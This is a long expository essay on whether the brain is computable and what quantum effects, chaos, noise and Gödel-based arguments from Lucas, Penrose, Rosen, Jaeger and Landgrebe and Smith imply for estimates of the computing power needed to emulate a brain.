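The neural network starts with an uncomputable number in it. An example that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1981 seems worse, because it shows that the wave equation, which describes how sound spreads, can turn a computable initial wave into an uncomputable one.

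A wave that is the same in every direction around a central point shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance *r* from the centre. In suitable units, the height at the centre after one unit of time is f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the slope of f. The slope matters because the wave focuses as it converges on the centre. A ripple of very small height can still be steep if it is narrow enough.

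The initial wave is a sum of ripples, one for each program that halts. Program *n*'s ripple has height zero and slope 2^−*n* at distance 1. The longer the program takes to halt, the narrower and lower its ripple is, and a program that halts after *s* steps adds a ripple no higher than 2^−*s*. A computer can calculate the initial height at any point to any given accuracy by running finitely many programs for a limited number of steps, because the remaining ripples are too low to matter. The initial wave is therefore computable. But its slope at distance 1 is the sum of 2^−*n* over every program that halts, and the height of the wave at the centre one unit of time later equals that sum. No Turing machine can compute this number, because its binary digits solve the halting problem.

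Copeland and Shagrir regard Pour-El and Richards's result as a potential counterexample to the bold thesis. They report Itamar Pitowsky's objections that such a complicated initial wave would hardly arise naturally and that physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal places. In the example above, a program that halts after 100 steps leaves a ripple at most 2^−100 units high, or about 8 × 10^−31. If the unit is a metre, that is far smaller than an atom, and sound cannot have ripples smaller than the molecules that carry it. Pitowsky did accept that the result proves that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability.

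In 2002, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied with a proof that a Turing machine can compute the later wave if it receives the slopes of the initial wave, as well as its heights, to any accuracy it needs. They also proved that the later wave is computable under other standard measures of how close two waves are, which account for slopes as well as heights. In the example, the initial slope already contains the uncomputable number, and the focusing only makes it visible as a height. They concluded that the result probably could not help anyone build a wave computer more powerful than a Turing machine.

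### Black holes and endless lattices

Other proposals rely on unlimited time or size instead of unlimited precision. In general relativity, clocks in different places can run at different rates. David Malament and Mark Hogarth studied spacetimes in which one traveller's endless future lies within another's finite past. Copeland and Shagrir describe how this could give the effect of an accelerating Turing machine. A computer runs a program and signals an observer only if the program halts. The computer has unlimited time to run while an hour passes on the observer's clock, so if no signal has arrived by the end of that hour, the program never halts.

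The most realistic versions place the machines near a huge, slowly rotating black hole, in conditions unlike any inside a skull. Their designers suggest that people might build such a machine. Critics reply that the signal could gain so much energy on its way that it destroys the observer, and that an endless computation needs endless memory. Ziegler adds that nobody knows whether suitable spacetimes exist in our universe.

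The undecidability of the spectral gap problem depends on materials having unlimited size. A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next one up. A material is "gapped" if this difference exists and "gapless" if the energies above the lowest form a continuous range. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material, whether it is gapped or gapless from a description of how neighbouring particles interact. They designed a lattice of atoms whose gap depends on whether a given program halts.

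Their proof uses an infinite lattice. Calculating the energy levels of a finite lattice is a finite problem, though possibly an enormous one. They point out that the result still affects growing finite lattices, because a lattice can switch from gapless to gapped at a size that no algorithm can predict. They also admit that their model is highly artificial. Copeland and Shagrir treat the result as a challenge to the super-bold thesis, which covers general questions about physical systems, and not to the bold thesis, which covers simulation. A brain has a fixed, finite number of parts, so the problem of an endlessly growing lattice does not arise.

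In 2025 Mir Faizal and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from undecidability. They argued from results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any purely algorithmic theory of physics must leave some physical truths unprovable, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. If this reasoning were sound, it would also cast doubt on simulating brains. But it conflates simulating a system with answering every question about its future, two tasks that Copeland and Shagrir had already distinguished. A computer may be able to simulate a system even if some truths about that system are unprovable.

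### Chaos and the exact course of a brain

If the brain is chaotic, which Sandberg and Bostrom consider very plausible, a simulation will diverge from the original brain even if its rounding errors are smaller than the noise. They cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every 10 milliseconds. A simulation with 24 bits of precision starts with errors of about one part in 17 million, which become as large as the signal after 24 doublings, or about a quarter of a second. Each extra bit delays this by only 10 milliseconds, so following the brain's exact course for an hour would take about 360,000 bits for every quantity. A scan would also have to measure the brain's initial state that precisely, although noise changes almost all of those bits from one moment to the next.

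Chaos makes tiny differences visible, just as repeated multiplication by nine brings up the hidden digits of a weight. In a noisy brain, the digits that come up would come largely from recent noise, so a chaotic brain could not reliably get answers from uncomputable digits in its own state.

The original brain could not repeat its exact course either. If it were returned to an earlier state and run again, different random events would soon lead it to different thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that a simulation follow a course the original might have taken. For a copy of a particular person's brain, they add that its activity should be more like that brain's than like any other's, and that it should keep most of the person's memories and skills.

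This more modest aim is also harder to test. A researcher has to compare the typical behaviour of the emulation and the original over many trials, instead of comparing them moment by moment. An emulation could also stay close to the original for a minute but drift away over months if a small bias in its learning rules accumulates.

### Random events in the brain

Some of the brain's noise may be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a synapse may contain so few molecules of a certain kind that a single chance collision sets off a chain of chemical changes. Noise can also help a sensory cell detect a faint rhythm, an effect called stochastic resonance. If a cell fires only when its input reaches 1, and the rhythm peaks at 0.8, the cell never responds. With some noise added, the input sometimes reaches 1, most often at the peaks, so the cell's firing starts to follow the rhythm. An emulation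 that left out the noise would lose this ability.

A program can supply noise with a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a short number called a seed and calculates a long sequence that looks random. The sequence is computable and eventually repeats. Stochastic resonance depends on the strength of the noise and how it is spread across frequencies. Sandberg and Bostrom see no reason why stochastic resonance should fail with pseudorandom noise, as long as the sequence takes long enough to repeat.

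A pseudorandom number generator with very little memory can supply a brain emulation for a lifetime without repeating. An emulation that used a new random number for each of 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second for 80 years would need about 2.5 × 10^27 numbers. A generator that stores 128 bits can go through as many as 3 × 10^38 states before it repeats.

A truly random infinite sequence is uncomputable, but only finitely many random events affect a brain in its lifetime, and any finite sequence is computable because a program can contain a list of its digits. Szudzik explains that randomness does not make a useful hypercomputer either. A detector that produces random 0s and 1s might happen to produce the answers to an uncomputable problem, but it might equally well have produced any other sequence, so nobody can rely on it to calculate anything.

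Pseudorandom noise would not be enough if what looks like noise in the brain carried information that behaviour depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence for such hidden variables, and in an informal table of complications they rate true randomness as "very unlikely" to be necessary. If true randomness were necessary and carried no hidden information, a device that generates random numbers from quantum events could supply it.

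They also point out that hypercomputation in the brain, if it existed, might be hard to detect directly. One could look for it in what people can do instead of in the physics of neurons. A clear example of a mental ability that no Turing machine could have would rule out emulation on an ordinary computer, whatever the mechanism behind the ability. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed mathematical insight as such an ability.

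## Arguments that minds or organisms cannot be computed

Penrose's argument about mathematical insight relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas had already used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines, so philosophers usually call this the Lucas-Penrose argument. Other writers think that living things in general cannot be computed, because of how they maintain themselves or decide what matters to them. Some of these critics conclude that no computer could do everything a brain does, while others conclude only that nobody could ever obtain the right program. The two conclusions have different consequences for an estimate of computing power.

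### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of starting statements, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, now called the system's Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system could prove this sentence, it could also prove that the sentence has a proof, which contradicts the sentence, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of its Gödel sentence, which makes the sentence true.

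Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so one could write them down as the axioms and rules of a formal system.
2. If this system is consistent, the machine can never produce the system's Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
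4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

One could give the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom, but Lucas replied that this creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences also fails, because the instruction to do so is a finite rule, and the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had objected in 1950 that nobody can outdo all machines at once in this way. Lucas thought he had to outdo only one, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine must say which machine it is.

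### Consistency and error

Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To assert the sentence itself, a person must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they may be consistent without being able to prove it.

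Lucas answered that minds can use informal arguments from outside the system, and that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes the main difficulties with this answer. Gerhard Gentzen proved that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but he had to use assumptions from outside it, and their consistency can be questioned too. It is also unclear how people could step outside their own minds to check that their minds are consistent. Even if people must assume that they are consistent, they could still be wrong.

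People may be inconsistent. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove its Gödel sentence along with everything else, and step 2 does not apply to it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines of this sort. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a claim when they notice that it contradicts another, and they are not willing to believe just anything. This is true of contradictions that people notice, but they might never notice one that is buried deeply enough. Lucas himself gave the example of naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

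Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, one has to understand the system's rules, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. If the rules included the strengths of 10^14 synapses, a person who read one per second for 80 years would get through about 2.5 × 10^9 of them, or one in 40,000. Lucas said that other mathematicians and computers could help. That might be enough in principle, but it would then be unclear whether a single human mind had outdone the machine.

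People also seem to have limits of the same kind. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that this sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Few would conclude that other people's minds work on a different principle from his.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem does not determine which, although Lucas thought Gödel clearly favoured the first. Lucas's argument requires the first, so he has to show that people know more about their own consistency than a machine could.

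### Penrose's version and his new physics

Penrose tried to strengthen the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that the book contains two arguments, of which most readers had overlooked the newer and more interesting one. It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning.
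2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures everything I can work out from that supposition, so it can prove the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

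The contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, but the false one need not be that my reasoning is computable. Chalmers thought the weakest point was the claim in step 2 that I know I am sound, and he argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the argument gives no reason to deny that my reasoning is computable.

The history of mathematics also makes it hard to be confident that mathematicians reason soundly. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody showed that it was wrong until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. Kempe's proof presumably seemed beyond doubt to many who accepted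 it, so what mathematicians feel certain of can still be wrong.

Penrose also argued that if people can do something uncomputable and the brain is a physical system, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. Quantum mechanics in its present form would not be enough, so he predicted a new theory and suggested that its effects occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chalmers thought that readers who reject the Gödel argument have little reason to accept this. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that the conclusion about physics would follow even if the Gödel argument succeeded.

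The brain could still use quantum effects even if Lucas was wrong. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, which calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", treats that possibility as a completely separate issue. Effects that obey current quantum theory might increase the computing power needed to simulate a brain, but they would not make the brain uncomputable.

New versions of the logical argument still appear. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, claims that a Turing machine cannot answer the question "Is your memory infinite?", although the mathematician who defined the machine can. Neither a program nor a person could discover that a tape is endless by inspecting it square by square. The mathematician knows the answer only because the machine's definition includes it, and a program given that definition could report it too.

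### What machine proofs show about mathematical insight

By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of new mathematical results. This does not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect. He accepted that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. Machine proofs also cannot show that a machine has an uncomputable ability, however many it produces. If a theorem has a proof in a formal system, a simple program on an ordinary Turing machine can find it by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each is a valid proof, although this might take longer than the age of the universe.

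The machine proofs count against the broader idea that people need uncomputable insight to do original mathematics, because ordinary computers can now do some of the same work, however a mathematician's brain does it.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough for a complete emulation of a mathematician. But an estimate of the computing power needed to match people's performance at most tasks would hardly change, because very little of the work people do consists of recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence. Lucas conceded that the question the machine cannot answer is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question", though it was enough for his purpose of showing that minds and machines are different. Penrose's claim would matter more if the uncomputable process contributed to understanding in general, but the Gödel argument does not show that it does.

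### Rosen and organisms that make themselves

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued, most fully in his 1991 book *Life Itself*, that no computable model of an organism can be complete because of how organisms maintain themselves. A cell uses enzymes to turn food into the materials it needs. The enzymes wear out, so something in the cell has to replace them, and something has to replace whatever does that. In a factory, this chain of makers leads outside to the people who built the machines. In an organism, according to Rosen, the chain forms a loop, because the organism makes everything in the chain. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation".

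Rosen described the loop with mathematical functions. A function *f* turns food into products, a second function uses the products to rebuild *f*, and a third rebuilds the second. The products supply the third function, so only food has to come from outside. Each function is partly defined by the others. Logicians call a definition impredicative if it defines something in terms of a whole that includes it. He concluded that a program could not contain such a loop, because it would have to specify one part before the others.

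In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied by writing a loop of this kind in the lambda calculus, the system of repeated substitution that Church had used in 1936. A function in the lambda calculus can take functions, including itself, as inputs, and a Turing machine can carry out every calculation in the system. The three researchers concluded that closure alone does not prevent a computer from modelling an organism, but allowed that a richer definition of life might.

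Simulating the chemistry is easier still. Suppose that two enzymes each help to make the other, and that every minute each loses a tenth of its amount and gains a tenth of the other's. If the amounts are 10 and 6, they will be 9.6 and 6.4 after one minute and 9.28 and 6.72 after two. Although the definitions are circular, the program only needs both amounts at one moment to calculate both at the next, so it does not have to decide which enzyme comes first.

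Rosen's followers can say that such a program tracks the chemistry but leaves out the organisation that makes the cell alive. This may be a good objection to a theory of life, but it would affect an estimate of computing power only if the missing organisation changed what the molecules did. The program would then predict the wrong amounts.

### Jaeger and colleagues on relevance

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problems that organisms face. An animal in a forest receives far more information than it can use, most of it ambiguous, and nobody has told it what problem to solve. Before it can reason about its situation, it has to pick out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization" and believe that every organism does it, including bacteria.

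Jaeger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", such as a game of chess, someone has defined all the possible states, moves and goals. In a "large world", much of this is undefined. They argue that an algorithm always operates in a small world, because its programmers must first specify its symbols and rules. It can mimic parts of a large world, but it cannot recognise a problem that its rules do not already contain, at least implicitly. They add that things are relevant only to a being with goals of its own. An organism has such goals because it will die if it fails to maintain itself, whereas people give a machine its goals.

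Their argument centres on a circle similar to Rosen's. An organism's goals affect which actions it considers, its actions change what its surroundings offer, and what the surroundings offer changes its goals. They conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this process, because each part helps define the others.

A blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper considers only classical notions of computation, and suggests that less conventional ways of processing information could solve the problem of relevance. The review concedes too much by accepting that classical computation cannot solve the problem.

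A better reply starts from Jaeger and colleagues' own distinction between simulating a process and claiming that the process is a computation. Even if relevance realization is not an algorithm, a computer might still simulate an animal that does it. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) draw the same distinction in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* and urge researchers to examine whether cognition is partly non-algorithmic. But they note that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some kind of infinity, so researchers have proved undecidability only in models of nature, not in nature itself.

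An emulation's small world would also differ from the one Jaeger and colleagues describe, because its programmers would specify how ion channels and synapses behave, not which things in a forest are worth noticing. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which they change, and that nobody has to understand how these components produce intelligence. If a brain uses its neurons to pick out what is relevant, an accurate model of the neurons would do so too, even without explicit rules for relevance. To rule this out, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that some of the underlying chemistry is uncomputable. They attribute relevance realization even to bacteria, so a complete and accurate simulation of one bacterium would count against their argument.

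Jaeger and colleagues' account could still raise estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model needs only the brain and some parts of the body. If an animal's sense of what matters depends on metabolism throughout its body, the model would have to include much more of the body and would need more computing power. The account also challenges estimates of the power needed to match human performance. If it is right, machines should keep failing at problems that nobody has defined for them, however much computing power they have. Experiments can test this prediction.

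### Landgrebe and Smith on models that nobody can obtain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain the model it would need. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer critics. A computer can only run a program, a program implements a mathematical model, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can model a complex system only in part. They define a complex system as one that evolves, takes in energy, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states, and they count all organisms as complex systems. They accept that the mind is physical and do not claim that the brain does anything uncomputable.

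Their formal argument uses the concept of ergodicity. A quantity X that varies over time is ergodic if its average over a single long history equals its average over all possible histories at one moment:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a loss of about 5% per round. If every player starts with £100, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence after 100 rounds, while the average across many players is about £13,000 because a few have become enormously rich.

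Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to make its average error on *n* training examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example *i*, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the error. The standard theory guarantees similar results on new examples if they come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations outside that distribution, so no training set can represent them adequately.

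Non-ergodicity alone does not justify this conclusion. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone can simulate it with a few lines of code. Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. The average over all histories is 50% heads, but any single history averages 70% or 30%, so the process is non-ergodic. A program that counts heads will still almost always identify the coin after 100 tosses. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that such simple examples do not generalise to real complex systems. They therefore need a further premise about the world, which the definition of ergodicity does not establish, that real situations change in ways that past experience gives no means of anticipating.

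### Their three objections to Deutsch's principle

A critic might answer that a brain is a finite physical system, so by Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections.

**The principle is unproven.** They correctly call it a conjecture, and add that physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. But simulating a brain requires only that the brain's processes are computable, which is a much weaker claim than the principle.

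Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could obtain the inputs needed to simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics, though they do not deny that a computer could calculate the result from them. The simulation would need the equation for the brain's energy, the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

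This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but brain emulation does not require such a copy if the brain has scale separation. A model with ten numbers for each of 10^15 synapses would need 10^16 numbers, ten billion times fewer than one per particle. Exact starting conditions are also unnecessary if the model only has to follow a course that the brain might have taken. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence requires the whole system to work, noting that psychoactive drugs disturb the mind by disrupting only part of the system. Drugs act by changing the brain's chemistry, so this example shows that a model without chemistry might fail. But a model can include chemical concentrations without tracking every particle.

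The objection has some force even for less detailed models. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that biologically detailed models often have many free parameters that modellers have to set. They list scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as requirements separate from running the model. If researchers could never measure how strong a synapse is or how it changes with experience, faster computers would not help. Landgrebe and Smith have identified a real obstacle but have not shown that it is permanent.

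**An exact copy of a brain would not predict an open environment.** It would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system, and Landgrebe and Smith think it would face the same forecasting problem as any other model. This is true, but it does not count against emulation, because a living brain also has only one history and cannot predict its environment either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and say that human brains have it. An exact copy of a brain, given the same sensory signals, would respond in the same way.

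### Systems that learn without modelling a brain

Developers can build a learning system without knowing the brain's equations, synapse strengths or starting state. They choose a general type of network and a measure of error, and training sets the network's internal numbers. The objection about missing data does not apply to these systems, so Landgrebe and Smith have to rely on their argument about changing distributions.

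Defenders of neural networks often reply by citing the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. Networks are therefore flexible enough to represent intelligent behaviour, if such behaviour is a function of this kind. But Landgrebe and Smith correctly observe that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. The theorem also applies only to a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, while people live in surroundings that keep changing.

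Their own argument has a similar gap. When the distribution changes, the theory no longer guarantees that a learning program will succeed, but this does not mean the program will fail. Human brains have no such guarantee either. Evolution and personal experience shaped them in past environments, yet they cope well enough with new ones. Some physical mechanism makes this possible, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why no trained network could have a mechanism with the same effect. They do say that no suitable training data could ever exist, because much practical skill is unconscious. This might be a problem for a system that learns only from written records, but a robot can also learn from the results of its own movements.

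They predict that machines will fail on symbol sequences that are absent from their training material. This prediction needs to be more precise, because almost every long sentence is a new sequence, and language models handle new sentences all the time. If they mean new kinds of problem, they need to define how different a problem must be to count as new.

The evidence Landgrebe and Smith cite is mixed. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, but some models could reproduce published solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which its designers built partly from private code to prevent this, the leading models scored about 23% when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the SWE-bench Pro problems were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the difference. Even a score of 23% is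 hard to explain if machines cannot cope with unfamiliar material at all. They accept that flawed tests weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible.

### What each argument would do to an estimate

These arguments lead to different outcomes for a figure in FLOP/s.

| Outcome | Power needed to emulate a brain | Power needed to match its performance |
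|---|---|---|
| No finite amount of computing is enough, because behaviour depends on something uncomputable. | No figure is correct for a complete emulation. | A figure still makes sense for every task that does not need the uncomputable ability. |
| A computer could run the model, but nobody can obtain it. | The figure may be correct, but it cannot show when an emulation will exist. | The figure is unaffected, unless learning systems also fail. |
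| Something in the brain is uncomputable but makes no difference to behaviour. | The figure stands. | The figure stands. |

Lucas, Penrose and Rosen argue for the outcome in the top row. Jaeger and colleagues do too if they mean that no computer could reproduce an organism's behaviour, but not if they mean only that the organism is not itself computing. Landgrebe and Smith argue for the middle row. They think that even a computer a million times more powerful than any estimate of what simulating a brain requires would not be enough, because there would be no adequate model to run on it. A forecaster who accepts a weaker version of their view, in which the measurements are possible but very difficult, should expect an emulation to arrive later than the necessary hardware.

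The bottom row is the exception that Sandberg and Bostrom make when they assume that brain activity is computable. It would apply if, for example, an uncomputable process affected molecules in a neuron but never changed when the neuron fired or how its connections developed. It might also apply if the process affected only conscious experience. An emulation would then behave like the original person but might not have the same experiences, and Sandberg and Bostrom treat having them as a separate standard of success. Penrose cannot accept this outcome, because he infers uncomputable physics from the theorems that mathematicians prove, and those theorems could not be evidence for physics that made no difference to behaviour.

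## Computable but expensive: quantum effects and complexity

None of the arguments so far shows that a brain does anything uncomputable, but simulating a computable brain could still take far more computing power than anyone could supply. Some physicists suspect it would, because quantum mechanics would affect the computation needed to run an emulation. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists has also argued that training a machine to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation.

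### The extended Church-Turing thesis

The extended Church-Turing thesis holds that a classical computer can simulate any physical process efficiently. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*³, where *n* is the size of the system. With *n*³, doubling the size multiplies the number of steps by eight. Exponential growth, such as 2^*n*, is too fast to count as efficient. Ziegler mentions one fact in favour of the thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine with at most a polynomial slowdown.

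Quantum mechanics is the main reason to doubt that an ordinary computer can simulate every physical system efficiently. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basic states, 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition, which combines both states with a numerical weight for each. Two qubits have four joint states (00, 01, 10 and 11), each with its own weight, and *n* qubits have 2^*n*. When qubits are entangled, describing each one separately does not determine these weights, so a program that tracks the whole state has to store them all. At 16 bytes per weight, 30 qubits take 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Fifty qubits take about 18 million gigabytes, and 300 qubits have more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe.

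The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1982 that this growth makes simulating large quantum systems impractical on ordinary computers, and proposed using a computer made of quantum parts instead. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed how such a machine could work. If each particle interacts with only a few others, the machine can divide time into short steps and apply each interaction in turn to the qubits involved. The number of operations then grows only polynomially with the number of particles.

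Most experts believe that no classical method can do equally well, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the extended thesis is false. The bold thesis could still be true, because it sets no limit on the number of steps. Classical computers can simulate some quantum systems efficiently, such as those whose parts are only slightly entangled.

### Microtubules as quantum computers

Brains consist of atoms, which obey quantum mechanics, but simulating a brain requires exponential computing resources only if the brain maintains large entangled states and its behaviour depends on them. The best-known proposal of this kind is "orchestrated objective reduction" (Orch OR), by Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes 24 nanometres (nm) wide that help cells keep their shape. In Orch OR, units of tubulin, the protein that forms the tubes' walls, compute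 in superpositions of different shapes until gravity makes the superpositions collapse. Without the uncomputable physics that Penrose infers from his Gödel argument, microtubules would be an ordinary quantum computer, which a Turing machine could simulate with an enormous amount of computation.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the brain's neurons contain 10^16 microtubules and supposed that each stores one qubit. A classical computer would then need 2^(10^16) weights to simulate them, a number about 3 × 10^15 digits long. If entanglement never extends beyond a single cell, the brain is instead a network of 10^11 quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. Simulating this network would take far fewer weights, but still about 10^39,000 for each cell.

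The listed inputs give about 4 × 10^11 microtubules in a brain of 1.4 litres, not 10^16. These inputs are 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill one thirtieth of the brain. The correction does not make the simulation feasible on a classical computer, since a few hundred fully entangled qubits are already too many.

The physicist Jack Tuszyński made a different estimate by assuming that microtubules process information classically. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would need 10^19 bytes of memory and 10^28 FLOP/s, or a billion operations per second for every byte. Ten billion computers running at 10^18 FLOP/s each could supply that computing power. That much hardware is far out of reach today, but the amount can be calculated.

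Sandberg and Bostrom object that if microtubules had so much computing power, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially as neurons use a lot of energy. Microtubules also occur in other kinds of cell, so the same reasoning would give a liver great computing power. They think it "very unlikely" that emulation needs quantum computation. If it did, emulation would require a quantum computer. The scanning methods now proposed would also fail, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and slicing up a brain would destroy any superpositions in it.

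### How long quantum states last

A quantum computer works only while its superpositions survive. Suppose a tiny grain in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule that bounces off it carries away information about where the grain is, and from then on the grain behaves as if it were in one place or the other. Physicists call this decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would end a superposition in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so if the neuron is in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million ions are on both sides of the membrane at once. A collision with any one of them ends the superposition. A single ion's superposition would last about 10^−14 seconds, so the neuron's would last about 10^−20 seconds.

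For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance, or "kink", that travels along the tube and might be in two places at once. The electric pull of nearby ions destroys this superposition after a time of about

τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest outside ion, *m* and *q* are that ion's mass and charge, *T* is the temperature, and *k* and *g* are physical constants. *N* is the number of charges in the superposition and *s* is the distance between its two positions. With about 1,000 charges and positions at least 24 nm apart, the formula gives 10^−13 seconds. Tegmark concluded that the brain processes involved in thought, which take milliseconds or longer, are classical by a margin of more than ten orders of magnitude.

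Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody had proposed, in which a kink is in two places at once. In Orch OR, tubulin molecules are in two shapes at once, and the positions of their atomic nuclei differ by only about the width of a nucleus. This makes *s* about ten million times smaller than in Tegmark's model. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative charge at opposite ends, and allowed for the surrounding fluid weakening electric forces. They suggested that a gel of the protein actin might form around bundles of microtubules and keep ions at a distance.

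| State in superposition | How long it would last | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | 10^−20 to 10^−19 seconds | Tegmark |
| A kink at two places on a microtubule | 10^−13 seconds | Tegmark |
| Tubulin in two shapes | 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds | Hagan and colleagues |
| Tubulin in two shapes, inside actin gel | 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds | Hagan and colleagues |

Most of the increase comes from the smaller value of *s*. A tiny displacement lasts longer because it has almost no effect on its surroundings, but for the same reason it would have almost no effect on the neuron, so the theory needs some mechanism to amplify it. The gel is another assumption.

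Hagan and colleagues also pointed out that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last less time at lower temperatures, whereas real quantum devices work best when cold. The 2004 paper *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this criticism is based on the wrong temperature range for the decoherence.

All these figures are calculations that depend on which superposition one assumes. Both sides agree, however, that a superposition of firing and not firing is very unlikely to survive, so quantum computation could not take place in the pattern of spikes. Tegmark also argued that any protected quantum process would decohere as soon as it affected the neurons. This argument is not decisive, because a quantum computer also loses its superpositions when someone reads out the answer, and the computation has finished by then.

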